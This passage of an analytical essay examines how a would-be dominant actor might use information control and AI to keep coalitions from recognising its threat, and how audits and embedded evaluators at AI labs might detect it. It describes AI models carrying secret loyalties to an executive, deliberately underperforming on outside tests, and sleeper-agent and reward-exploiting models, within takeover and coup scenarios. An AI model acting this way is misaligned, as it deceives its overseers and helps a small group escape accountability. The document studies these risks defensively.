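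A public announcement of invincibility helps the actor if members think it at least 40% likely to be true. Since the actor is invincible 20% of the time, it can make the announcement up to 50% of the time. For example, it could make it whenever it is invincible and three quarters of the time when it is of medium strength. Members who hear the announcement see a 60% chance of success at best, which isn't enough to make resisting strictly worthwhile. When they don't hear it, they know they can win, and they all resist. The best public message therefore gives the actor a 50% chance of survival.

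With private messages, the actor can do much better. It chooses the recipients at random, and everyone knows the scheme:

| Actor's condition | Probability | Resisters needed | Who gets message A | Who gets message B | Who gets message C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invincible | 0.2 | no number is enough | all five | nobody | nobody |
| Medium | 0.4 | four | two (40%) | three (60%) | nobody |
| Weak | 0.4 | two | nobody | four (80%) | one (20%) |

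A member with message A knows that the actor is either invincible or medium. The chance that the actor is invincible and this member gets A is 0.2. The chance that the actor is medium and this member gets A is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Given message A, the actor is therefore medium with probability 0.16/0.36, or 44%. Even if all the others were certain to resist, resistance would have only a 44% chance of success from this member's point of view, so it stays out.

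A member with message B knows that the actor is either medium or weak, so five resisters would certainly win. But it can work out that anyone with message A stays out. If the actor is medium, two members have A, which leaves at most three resisters when four are necessary. Resisting can therefore succeed only if the actor is weak. The chance that the actor is medium and the member gets B is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The chance that the actor is weak and the member gets B is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. Given message B, the probability that the actor is weak is 0.32/0.56, or 57%. This is just short of the 60% the member needs to resist, so it stays out too.

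The member with message C knows that the actor is weak and that a single ally would be enough. But it also knows that the other four have message B and will stay out. It would be resisting alone, so it does nothing. As a result, nobody ever resists, and the actor always survives.

When the actor is weak, all five members know that together they could beat it, because an invincible actor never sends B or C. But this isn't common knowledge, because a member with B can't rule out that two others have A, and a member with A can't rule out that the actor is invincible. As in the electronic mail game, the possibility that some members doubt the actor can be beaten affects even those who know it can.

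Private messages can protect the actor even if it is very unlikely to be invincible. Suppose it is invincible 2% of the time, medium 49% and weak 49%. It would survive 5% of the time with the best public message, but every time with a longer chain of seven private messages built in the same way. In the original example, an actor limited to two messages would survive about 78% of the time, which is still much better than 50%.

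### What the scheme requires

The members must know the proportions and trust the actor to keep to them. Economists call this commitment, and it is often unrealistic, because a weak actor might be tempted to send everyone message A. If members expected that, A would no longer scare them. Li and colleagues point out that a weak actor has nothing to gain by cheating when the scheme saves it in every condition, as it does here. But the members would still have to learn the proportions, and the actor would have trouble telling them without revealing that it plans to deceive them.

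The actor must also be the members' only source of information. If a member who received A compared messages with a member who received B, both would learn that the actor is medium, because only a medium actor sends both. If all five met and showed each other their messages, they would have common knowledge of the actor's condition and could resist together. Allied governments routinely compare intelligence, so this assumption is much less plausible for them than for citizens who are afraid to talk politics. An actor trying something similar with governments would first need to make them distrust each other.

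The scheme also depends on the members reasoning well about each other. A member with B that never considered what the others had received would think the actor was beatable and might resist. In the butcher-and-baker experiment, about half of the players tried to cooperate when they had only shared knowledge, which suggests that many people would break the chain by accident. Careful government analysts might be easier to paralyse.

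Few actors could meet all these conditions, so the result is best seen as an upper limit on what controlling information can achieve. An actor could still benefit from a rough version, for example by letting one government see an impressive weapons test, showing another an ordinary one, and leaving each unsure what the other had seen.

### When propaganda fails

Kyriazis and Lou (2025), in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games*, study a simpler kind of propaganda, in which a regime exaggerates its strength to everyone. They find that, depending on what attackers stand to lose, this propaganda sometimes saves no regime.

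When attacking requires little sacrifice, so many people attack a vulnerable regime that it would lose more by exaggerating enough to stop them than it would gain by staying in power. Some stronger regimes still exaggerate to reduce the number of attackers, but they would have survived anyway. When attacking requires a very large sacrifice, the regimes that survive have little to gain from exaggerating, so they don't. Propaganda saves regimes that would otherwise have fallen only when the sacrifice is between these extremes. This differs from Edmond's conclusion that, when the sacrifice is less than half of what success is worth, propaganda saves some regimes whenever they find it worth using.

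Propaganda can work across a very wide range of losses from attacking. With the same propaganda cost as in the table of Edmond's results and a typical error of 0.3, it works if citizens lose between about 0.05 and 0.77 by attacking. If the typical error is 0.1, it works for almost any loss up to about 0.95. A loss of 0.6 is well inside both ranges, so somebody would have to remove nearly all of it to make propaganda fail by making resistance easier. Kyriazis and Lou agree with Edmond that propaganda becomes fully effective as private information becomes extremely precise. They suspect that it always works if the first small exaggeration costs almost nothing.

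Opponents can also send messages of their own. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) models an opposition leader who knows the regime's true strength and makes it look weaker in the reports citizens receive, while the regime makes itself look stronger. Some citizens are committed partisans who will attack the regime no matter what they hear, and neither side knows how many there are. The more the opposition would gain from the regime's fall, relative to the cost of its messages, the more it slants the reports and the stronger a regime has to be to survive. Both sides slant the reports more when citizens' information is more precise, because citizens then respond more strongly to what they hear.

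Lukyanov and Makhmudova conclude that a regime on the brink of collapse stays silent while the opposition speaks, but their formulas don't support this. In the case they solve fully, where attacking costs 0.5, both sides make the same effort at the tipping point and cancel each other out. They also assume that citizens take every report at face value. This assumption may fit people overwhelmed by conflicting stories, but it probably overstates the power of both sides' messages.

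Edmond's paper also includes a version with an opposition, in which citizens take manipulation into account. By answering the regime's propaganda, the opposition brings down some regimes that would otherwise have survived. But if citizens' information is precise enough, the regime still does better than if neither side manipulated information. In Edmond's examples, though, achieving the same effect is harder for the opposition than for the regime. If it were equally hard for both, their efforts would cancel out for every regime that survives. A coalition may therefore gain more from giving its members an easy way to publish what they know than from teaching them to be sceptical.

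### Censorship and distraction in China

A ruler can also hide information instead of distorting it. In *Conflict, Information, and Regime-Change*, Bosco, Colombo and Femminis (2025) model a ruler who chooses between free media and full censorship. Free media show the ruler what people are unhappy about, so the ruler can spend money to fix it, but also show people how unhappy everyone else is. In the model, rulers of intermediate strength prefer censorship because they have the most to fear from a coordinated revolt, while very strong and very weak rulers prefer free media. If rulers couldn't act on what they learned, they would all choose censorship.

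A government can let people complain, learn from their complaints and remove only what might help them act together. Bosco and colleagues give China as an example of a strong regime that tolerates some criticism.

The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found this pattern in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). In the first half of 2011, they downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services soon after the posts appeared, and later checked which were gone. Censors had removed about 13% of them, doing much of the work by hand.

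Chinese censors were much more likely to delete posts about events that could bring people together in person, whichever side the posts took. Posts that attacked the state, its leaders or its policies were no more likely to be deleted than other posts. During protests in Inner Mongolia, for example, censors deleted support for the government as well as criticism of it. They also deleted posts about a false rumour that iodised salt would protect people from radiation after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. The rumour had little to do with politics, but it had sent crowds out to buy salt. The main exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which the censors removed at high rates even when no crowd was likely to form.

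This only partly fits Kuran's theory of hidden discontent, because Chinese users could read plenty of complaints. They had much less chance to see that others were willing to act. Coalition members need to see that too, so an actor facing a group of governments might tolerate critical speeches but work hard to stop a joint declaration.

The 2013 study covers only posts that appeared online at least briefly, so it misses anything that automatic filters blocked first or that people were too afraid to write. Its data also predate Xi Jinping's rise to power in late 2012 and the tighter controls that followed, so censors may now tolerate less criticism than the study found.

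In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), the same researchers studied posts that the government produced itself. They used a leaked archive of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in the southern city of Ganzhou, which contained 43,757 such posts from 2013 and 2014. Government employees had written nearly all of them, apparently as part of their ordinary jobs, and hardly any of the posts argued with anyone. Many people had believed that the government paid members of a "50 cent party" half a yuan per post to argue with its critics.

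Most of the posts praised China, honoured revolutionary heroes or expressed patriotic feelings. They came in bursts, some just after events that might have led to unrest, such as the 2013 riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, and a 2014 railway station explosion in Ürümqi, the regional capital. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the aim was to change the subject. Arguing about a riot would have kept people thinking about it and shown them that others cared. A burst of cheerful posts makes it harder for any one event to hold everyone's attention, so fewer people can assume that everyone else has noticed it. The posts may also have made the government look more popular than it was, much like the exaggeration in Edmond's model.

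Distracting people is much easier than sending the private messages that Li and colleagues describe. The government only needs to act quickly when an event starts to attract attention. It doesn't need to control every source, tell each person something different or make anyone believe a particular claim.

King, Pan and Roberts estimated from the Zhanggong posts that the Chinese government produced about 448 million posts a year. That figure is uncertain because it assumes the whole country behaved like one district. The posts show what the government did and when, but not whether it prevented any protests. Some bursts of posts followed events that might have faded anyway.

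## What could AI add to a would-be dominant actor's means of preventing recognition?

Government employees wrote nearly all of the fabricated posts from Zhanggong, and China's censors did much of their work by hand. AI can take over much of this labour. It also makes new tactics practical, such as holding a separate conversation with every citizen. The table lists four ways AI could help an aspiring dominant actor keep others from recognising a threat together.

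| What the actor does | What changes in the models | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Makes support for it look wider than it is | The share of people who appear to oppose it | Real campaigns, but no measured effect on coordination |
| Tells each person something different | Each person's beliefs about the actor and about the others | Experiments on political opinions, not on coordination |
| Makes it riskier to move first | The cost of resisting and the number of early movers | Observed in Chinese cities |
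| Needs fewer people to know or agree | The chance that a warning gets out | Mostly conjecture |

### Making support look wider than it is

In 2016, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of exposure to posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite these findings but think AI could remove the cost and speed constraints that limited such campaigns.

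They are concerned about AI swarms, groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, remember past exchanges and pursue one goal while each writes in its own way. One operator could run thousands of these agents with little supervision. The agents could join separate communities, learn what each one responds to and promote the same view in all of them. Readers would then see people who seem to have nothing in common agreeing with each other. This false appearance of widespread agreement is called synthetic consensus.

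In Kuran's model of hidden discontent, a swarm of fake accounts lowers the visible share of opponents. Suppose everyone secretly opposes the government, and each person will speak out once more than 10% of the public does. If 1,000 people post about politics and 150 of them (15%) openly oppose the government, the rest should soon follow. But if the government adds 600 loyal accounts that pass for people, the opponents make up only 150 of 1,600, or 9.4%, and nobody joins them, even though everyone still opposes the government. If only 110 people had spoken out, 100 fake accounts would have been enough to keep the rest silent.

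A swarm could also pose as the opposition. In Lohmann's account of the Leipzig protests, people at home learned little from marchers they took for committed dissidents. Thousands of fake radicals online might lead people to mistake a real crowd of moderates for committed dissidents too.

Readers could subtract the fake accounts if they knew how many there were, but they usually won't know. Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly where platforms reward coordinated messages, and think people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets.

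An operator can also get a similar effect with real people's accounts. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser sends an instruction to supporters' phones, AI writes each supporter a different post in that person's style, and the supporters publish the posts under their own names. Readers wrongly assume that each supporter thought of the message independently.

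Such tools are already in use. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates large amounts of content. Kunst and colleagues write that researchers have documented GoLaxy campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. Another platform, LogiVote, writes comments for users to post and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. This evidence shows that people have built and sold these tools, but not how much the tools changed people's beliefs about one another.

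In the Saudi experiment, true information about other people changed behaviour, so convincing false information probably can too. But it might not change behaviour in the direction the actor wants. Where people free-ride, as the Hong Kong students may have done, making resistance look small could bring out the people the actor hoped to discourage.

Governments assessing an ally consider whether its voters and parliament would support a break with the actor, rather than counting posts. Suppose, as before, that each leader is 90% likely to decide to resist and 70% likely to get support at home. A member of the five-member game would then estimate an 85% chance that at least two allies will join it. If a swarm convinced it that each ally had only a 40% chance of support at home, its estimate would fall to 45%. The member would stay out, even if voters in the other countries were as willing as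 before.

### A different message for each person

In theory, an actor does best by telling different people different things, provided they don't compare what they heard. AI makes it easy to send many different messages. Two studies from 2026 tested how much AI can change people's minds, with very different results.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied open persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more if they were more persuasive. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. In another experiment,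 AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no connection with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

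Participants in these experiments had agreed to a debate, but most people who open a chatbot have not. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

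| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about basic income in a conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The single percentage point can't be distinguished from zero, although the change in attitudes is statistically significant. One reason for the weak effect is that 40% of users in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added new features to steer everyone towards economic topics. That can't be the whole explanation, because even among users who received the covert arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats had offered more openings received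 over twice as many covert arguments as other users, but were no more persuaded.

The open conversation's lead would probably shrink over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 3 would remain. A covert campaign can last for years, though Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that its effect grew from week to week.

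Neither study measured what people expected others to do, which is what matters most to a coalition. As a rough illustration, suppose that an actor's messages lowered a member's estimate of each partner's willingness by as many points as they moved support for basic income. A member of the five-member game would then see these chances of at least two allies:

| Original estimate for each partner | No messages | 1 point lower | 21 points lower |
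|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 81% | 51% |
| 45% | 61% | 59% | 24% |

Because the member needs a 60% chance, covert persuasion would stop only a coalition that was already close to failing, whereas open persuasion would also stop one that was not. But a government is unlikely to argue at length with a rival's chatbot, and it can call its partners afterwards.

An actor could more plausibly prevent recognition through the AI systems that officials already use for their own analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies behind the most persuasive systems can decide which positions those systems will argue for. Forethought suggests that AI systems with a hidden loyalty could give an actor's opponents misleading strategic advice. The covert chatbot in the American experiment struggled because its users rarely raised the right subject. That would be less of a problem when an analyst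 asks an AI system directly whether a partner government would join a coalition. Nobody has tested how well deception would work in that setting.

### Making it riskier to move first

A cascade needs somebody to start it. In the ten-member coalition, A resists alone because its cost of resisting is only 0.1. If the actor raised that cost to 0.2, A would wait for one other member to resist first, and nobody would start. Arresting or bribing A would have the same result. But A is hard for the actor to find, because people reveal their thresholds mainly by acting. AI surveillance could help the actor find early movers and raise their cost of resisting.

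The best evidence comes from China, where local police buy more facial-recognition AI after unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less surveillance is therefore misleading, since earlier unrest may have led to the surveillance. To address this, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used weather that makes unrest more likely. They tested whether such weather was followed by less unrest where the police had already bought more AI than where they had bought less.

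An increase of one standard deviation in the police's facial-recognition AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments. Unlike the weather, police purchases aren't close to random, so the places that bought more AI may have differed in other ways. The estimate for AI without cameras is also only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis.

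*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports a similar pattern in different data. It compares the locations of cameras found in 8.2 million street-view images with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved nearby. The paper's explanation is that a visible camera makes people careful about where they protest, while facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. In the ten-member coalition, a camera would make acting slightly riskier for every member, whereas facial recognition would single out A.

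Surveillance hasn't ended protest in China, where recorded dissent has kept rising (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026, *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*). In 2022, anger at Covid lockdowns grew into nationwide protests that directly criticised the central leadership, despite heavy censorship. This is compatible with the other two results, because surveillance can prevent some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures provoke more.

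Surveillance may also change who protests. A report on Turkey, Serbia and Georgia by the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) finds that younger people have kept protests going under surveillance, while people at higher risk stay away or hide their identities. By Lohmann's reasoning, such a crowd is a weaker signal, because people at home learn more from a marcher who has a lot to lose.

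Fear can also silence people online. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could flood a politician, journalist or whistleblower with abuse that looks spontaneous. The target might withdraw from public life before anyone worked out that the abuse was artificial. The first person to object would be hit hardest, since later objectors would share the abuse.

AI also makes censorship cheaper. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent in advance. Chinese models also refuse some requests themselves. In an experiment reported in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a request's potential to help people act together raised Chinese models' refusal rate by 27.1 percentage points, while hostility to the government raised it by 15.0. The human censors in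 the 2013 study also gave priority to stopping collective action but tolerated most criticism, so the models seem stricter. If people come to depend on AI to write and plan, a model that won't help them organise will slow early movers in particular, because they have no existing group to copy.

An aspiring dominant actor in a democracy might find much of the equipment already in place. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six surveillance and policing systems in countries including the United States, the Netherlands, Russia and China. It found that systems under different kinds of government shared many weaknesses, such as police using records collected for other purposes and staff not following the rules for human oversight.

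Against a coalition of governments, the equivalent would be to learn which member was about to object and threaten it before it did. Watching street protests with cameras would not deter a foreign ministry. AI could help with the spying, and some evidence suggests it already does. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) covers a suspected Chinese state-linked intelligence operation that misused Anthropic's AI model, Claude. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), Anthropic found and disrupted a series of surveillance operations by state-linked groups and spyware companies between January and July 2026. Some of the operations targeted dissidents living abroad.

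Those operations came to light because the users depended on an outside company that watched for misuse and published what it found. An actor with its own capable models wouldn't be exposed that way.

### Fewer people who must know or agree

Large plots are hard to keep secret. If each person who knows about a plan independently has a 1% chance of warning outsiders, the chance of at least one warning rises quickly with the number of people who know.

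| People who know about the plan | Chance of at least one warning |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 5 | 5% |

Real conspirators choose people they trust, so the true chances may be lower, but replacing 495 people with AI would still remove most of the risk. It would also remove people who might refuse or stall, as South Korean soldiers did in December 2024. When a refusal is public, everyone who sees it learns that the ruler's support is weaker than it looked.

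Forethought describes how a leader could get round such people. In one of its scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but managers object that these would reduce productivity. The system will therefore do legal things that a human engineer might have refused or reported, such as giving the next generation of AI a secret loyalty to the chief executive.

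A secret loyalty could then spread without further help from people. Each generation of AI would build the next and pass the loyalty on, until a system that carried it was running an army's weapons. The army might not test that system until years after the decisive step. The auditors might also have weaker AI than the company had used to hide the loyalty. Whoever controlled the weapons wouldn't need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

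Finally, a small group could keep the strongest AI for itself. Forethought noted in April 2025 that companies had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do. A model loyal to the group could also do badly on purpose when outsiders tested it. In Cotra's scenario, a company doesn't sell its best system, so its rivals and its own government judge the company by a weaker product.

If an actor hides its capability, coalition members underestimate the danger and are less likely to resist, but they also underestimate the actor's strength, so they would be more confident if they did resist. The first effect probably matters more, because nobody organises a coalition against a threat they don't see. By the time they see it, they may need five resisters instead of three.

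The absence of leaks could also reassure coalition members when it shouldn't. Suppose a member thinks there is a 70% chance that a company is planning a takeover, and a 90% chance that enough allies would join if it is. The chance of gaining by resisting is 63%, so the member is willing to resist. It then waits a year for a whistleblower, and none appears. If it believes a real plot would have had a 90% chance of leaking, it should lower its 70% estimate to 19%. But if the company has replaced most of its staff with AI, the chance of a leak might be only 5%. The correct estimate is then 69%, and the member should still be willing to resist, though only just. An actor therefore gains most from replacing staff with AI if its rivals don't realise how few people it now depends on.

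Parts of this have already happened on a small scale. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people after buying facial-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports on a leaked dataset that some analysts read as a sign that AI is replacing thousands of human censors. The dataset also shows that an automated system can leak. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, so the basic idea of a secret loyalty has experimental support.

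The complete scenarios remain conjecture. They require AI far beyond what existed when Forethought published them, and most of the military ones also require armies to give that AI control of their weapons. Replacing staff is also hard to hide, because hundreds of dismissed engineers might guess why they had lost their jobs. AI companies still employ many people who speak up, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic and as more than a thousand others did when they signed "Pacing the Frontier".

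Cotra is interested in two remedies, which are to require companies to sell any model they use internally and to require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. The first would give everyone a much better idea of what the leading company could do. But it conflicts with safety, because it would also put a model that is good at hacking or designing weapons on general sale. Both remedies would need an outside body to check that companies complied.

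### What could work against the actor

An aspiring dominant actor is unlikely to be the only one with capable AI. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. Unless faster AI research lets one of them pull far ahead, rivals can answer the actor's arguments with equally persuasive ones. Hackenburg and colleagues write that cheap AI persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

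A coalition's own AI is more useful against some of the four methods than others. The coalition can use AI to argue back, but not to question employees the actor no longer has. Answering a swarm with another swarm may also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning swarms could keep up, because their operators would refuse to deceive people and because platforms often reward outrage. Even if they did, nobody could tell from online posts how many real people opposed the actor. In the regime-change game, losing such a public signal helps a strong actor and hurts a weak one.

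People can notice suppression. Carrozza and colleagues observe that a post can spread within hours, and that deleting it can show people that something important has happened. If the coalition caught an actor secretly manipulating the publics of member states, the discovery could be the kind of public event, with a clear date, that governments need to act together.

But Schroeder and colleagues think some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that much of what they read is fake may stop believing anything. These people may even dismiss the operator's real opponents as bots. The effect depends a lot on what the exposure reveals. Proof that a named government ran ten thousand fake accounts in three allied countries gives those countries a shared grievance, whereas a general warning that the internet is full of fakes only makes each of them less sure of what the others' citizens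 think.

Distrust can also weaken the actor's own propaganda. The American users of the covert chatbot rated it as more biased than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Carrozza and colleagues suggest that heavy surveillance and censorship may make the Chinese government lose some of the public trust that keeps protest down.

People who stop believing what they hear fall back on what they thought before. In the earlier example of private messages, the coalition's members started out 80% sure that together they could beat the actor, so they could ignore its messages and still resist. But members who started out thinking the actor was harmless would ignore genuine warnings too. Widespread distrust is therefore likely to help an aspiring dominant actor early on, when few people have noticed the danger, and to hurt it once most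 have.

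## Could AI-assisted analysis produce shared recognition earlier?

An early warning helps a coalition only if its members believe it and know that the others believe it too. In June 1991, the mayor of Moscow told the American ambassador that four senior officials were plotting against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The ambassador passed the warning on, and Gorbachev dismissed it. Two months later, three of the four joined a committee that put him under house arrest.

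Someone had detected that plot but failed to convince the person who most needed to know. In a coalition, each convinced member must also learn that the others are convinced. AI could help most with detection, since it can search far more records than human analysts. It is less clear that AI could help governments believe the warning or rely on each other.

### Signs that outsiders can see

An actor that wants to dominate others through AI will probably need many chips. Satellite photographs and planning permits reveal large data centres, and AI could compare them with shipping records and electricity use. But outsiders can't see what the chips are doing. A company that moves most of its computing from customers to internal work might be trying to leave everyone else behind, or might just be training its next model.

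Forethought therefore recommends that AI developers share information about how they use their computing capacity. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this information. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would later compare the snapshots with the developer's records. Inspectors would also have to track chip sales, or an actor could train its model on chips they didn't know about.

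Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to detect manipulation by AI swarms. A network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international bodies would run it. They would look for accounts that act together more than chance would explain, and add evidence from journalists and whistleblowers. In severe cross-border cases, an impartial international body would investigate and publish a verified report, which national regulators could use as grounds for sanctions.

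The main difficulty is telling swarms from genuine grassroots movements, which also produce sudden bursts of similar posts. Operators can also train swarms to imitate these movements. If the observatory mistook real protesters for a swarm, it would help the actor silence them. The observatory would also miss an actor that was quietly building weapons or buying chips without trying to influence anyone.

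Political scientists have had some success forecasting more familiar threats to governments. In 2010, Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a statistical model of political instability around the world between 1955 and 2003. It distinguished countries heading for instability from those that stayed stable, two years ahead and with over 80% accuracy. It worked for both civil wars and peaceful reversals of democracy, and a country's type of government was the best predictor.

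A coalition can use a forecast like this to identify vulnerable countries, but not to find out whether anyone in them is plotting. The forecast also relies on decades of past cases. No company has ever used AI to take over a country, so nobody can train a forecasting system on such takeovers or measure how accurately it predicts them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

People inside an AI company can look for evidence that outsiders never see. Forethought wants auditors to check for secret loyalties by examining AI models, their training data and the code used to train them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this kind of audit. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to identify this hidden objective. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its training data, and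 failed. A hidden loyalty to a person might be harder to find than this objective, but the result suggests that auditors need more access than a customer has.

Evaluators began to get more access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks.

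METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A coalition would want to know this, because a company whose AI greatly accelerates its research could pull far ahead of its rivals. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found between 12 August and 29 October. Most of the team concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one wouldn't have surprised them.

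METR could also compare Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. According to Brinsa, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the public version of its August risk report, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, it gave a best estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which outsiders would have had little chance of noticing.

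OpenAI followed with a more limited programme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to subvert attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests.

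Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics point out that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could deter someone who wants to report a secret loyalty. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

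Apollo and OpenAI were already disagreeing in early December. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work, which might prevent a definite conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research saying that OpenAI had reduced the full scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

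The companies also influence what evaluators can tell everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Transluce's announcement each state that evaluator's terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessment | What the company can remove, or ask evaluators to remove | What evaluators can still publish |
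|---|---|---|
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic removed something, and whether the findings depended on it |
| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | Sensitive information in agreed categories (Anthropic decides what belongs in them) | Findings, which Anthropic can't veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How the missing information limits the conclusions |
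| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction leaves a serious gap for a coalition, because an actor that kept its strongest AI for itself would also keep it out of the public report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full version, but a board may not be able to restrain a popular leader, as the events of November 2023 showed.

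Companies can cause delays too. OpenAI can ask its assessors to publish later, and its principles include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if evaluators found evidence of a bid for power, it would give the actor time to finish that bid.

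These programmes are also designed mainly to detect misbehaviour by models rather than by executives. Apollo is checking whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might pass, because it would be doing what one of its developers intended.

### Most alarms could be false

Even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms, because real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose 1% of years contain a real attempt, and a detector catches 90% of attempts but also raises an alarm in 5% of the other years. Over 10,000 years, it would catch 90 of 100 attempts and raise 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 years. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be real.

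That is far below the 60% a member of the five-member coalition needs before it resists. Such an alarm could still justify a response that sacrifices less, such as a joint inspection. If the inspection lowered each member's payoff by 0.1 but was worth 1 when the threat was real, a 10% chance that the alarm was right would be enough to justify it.

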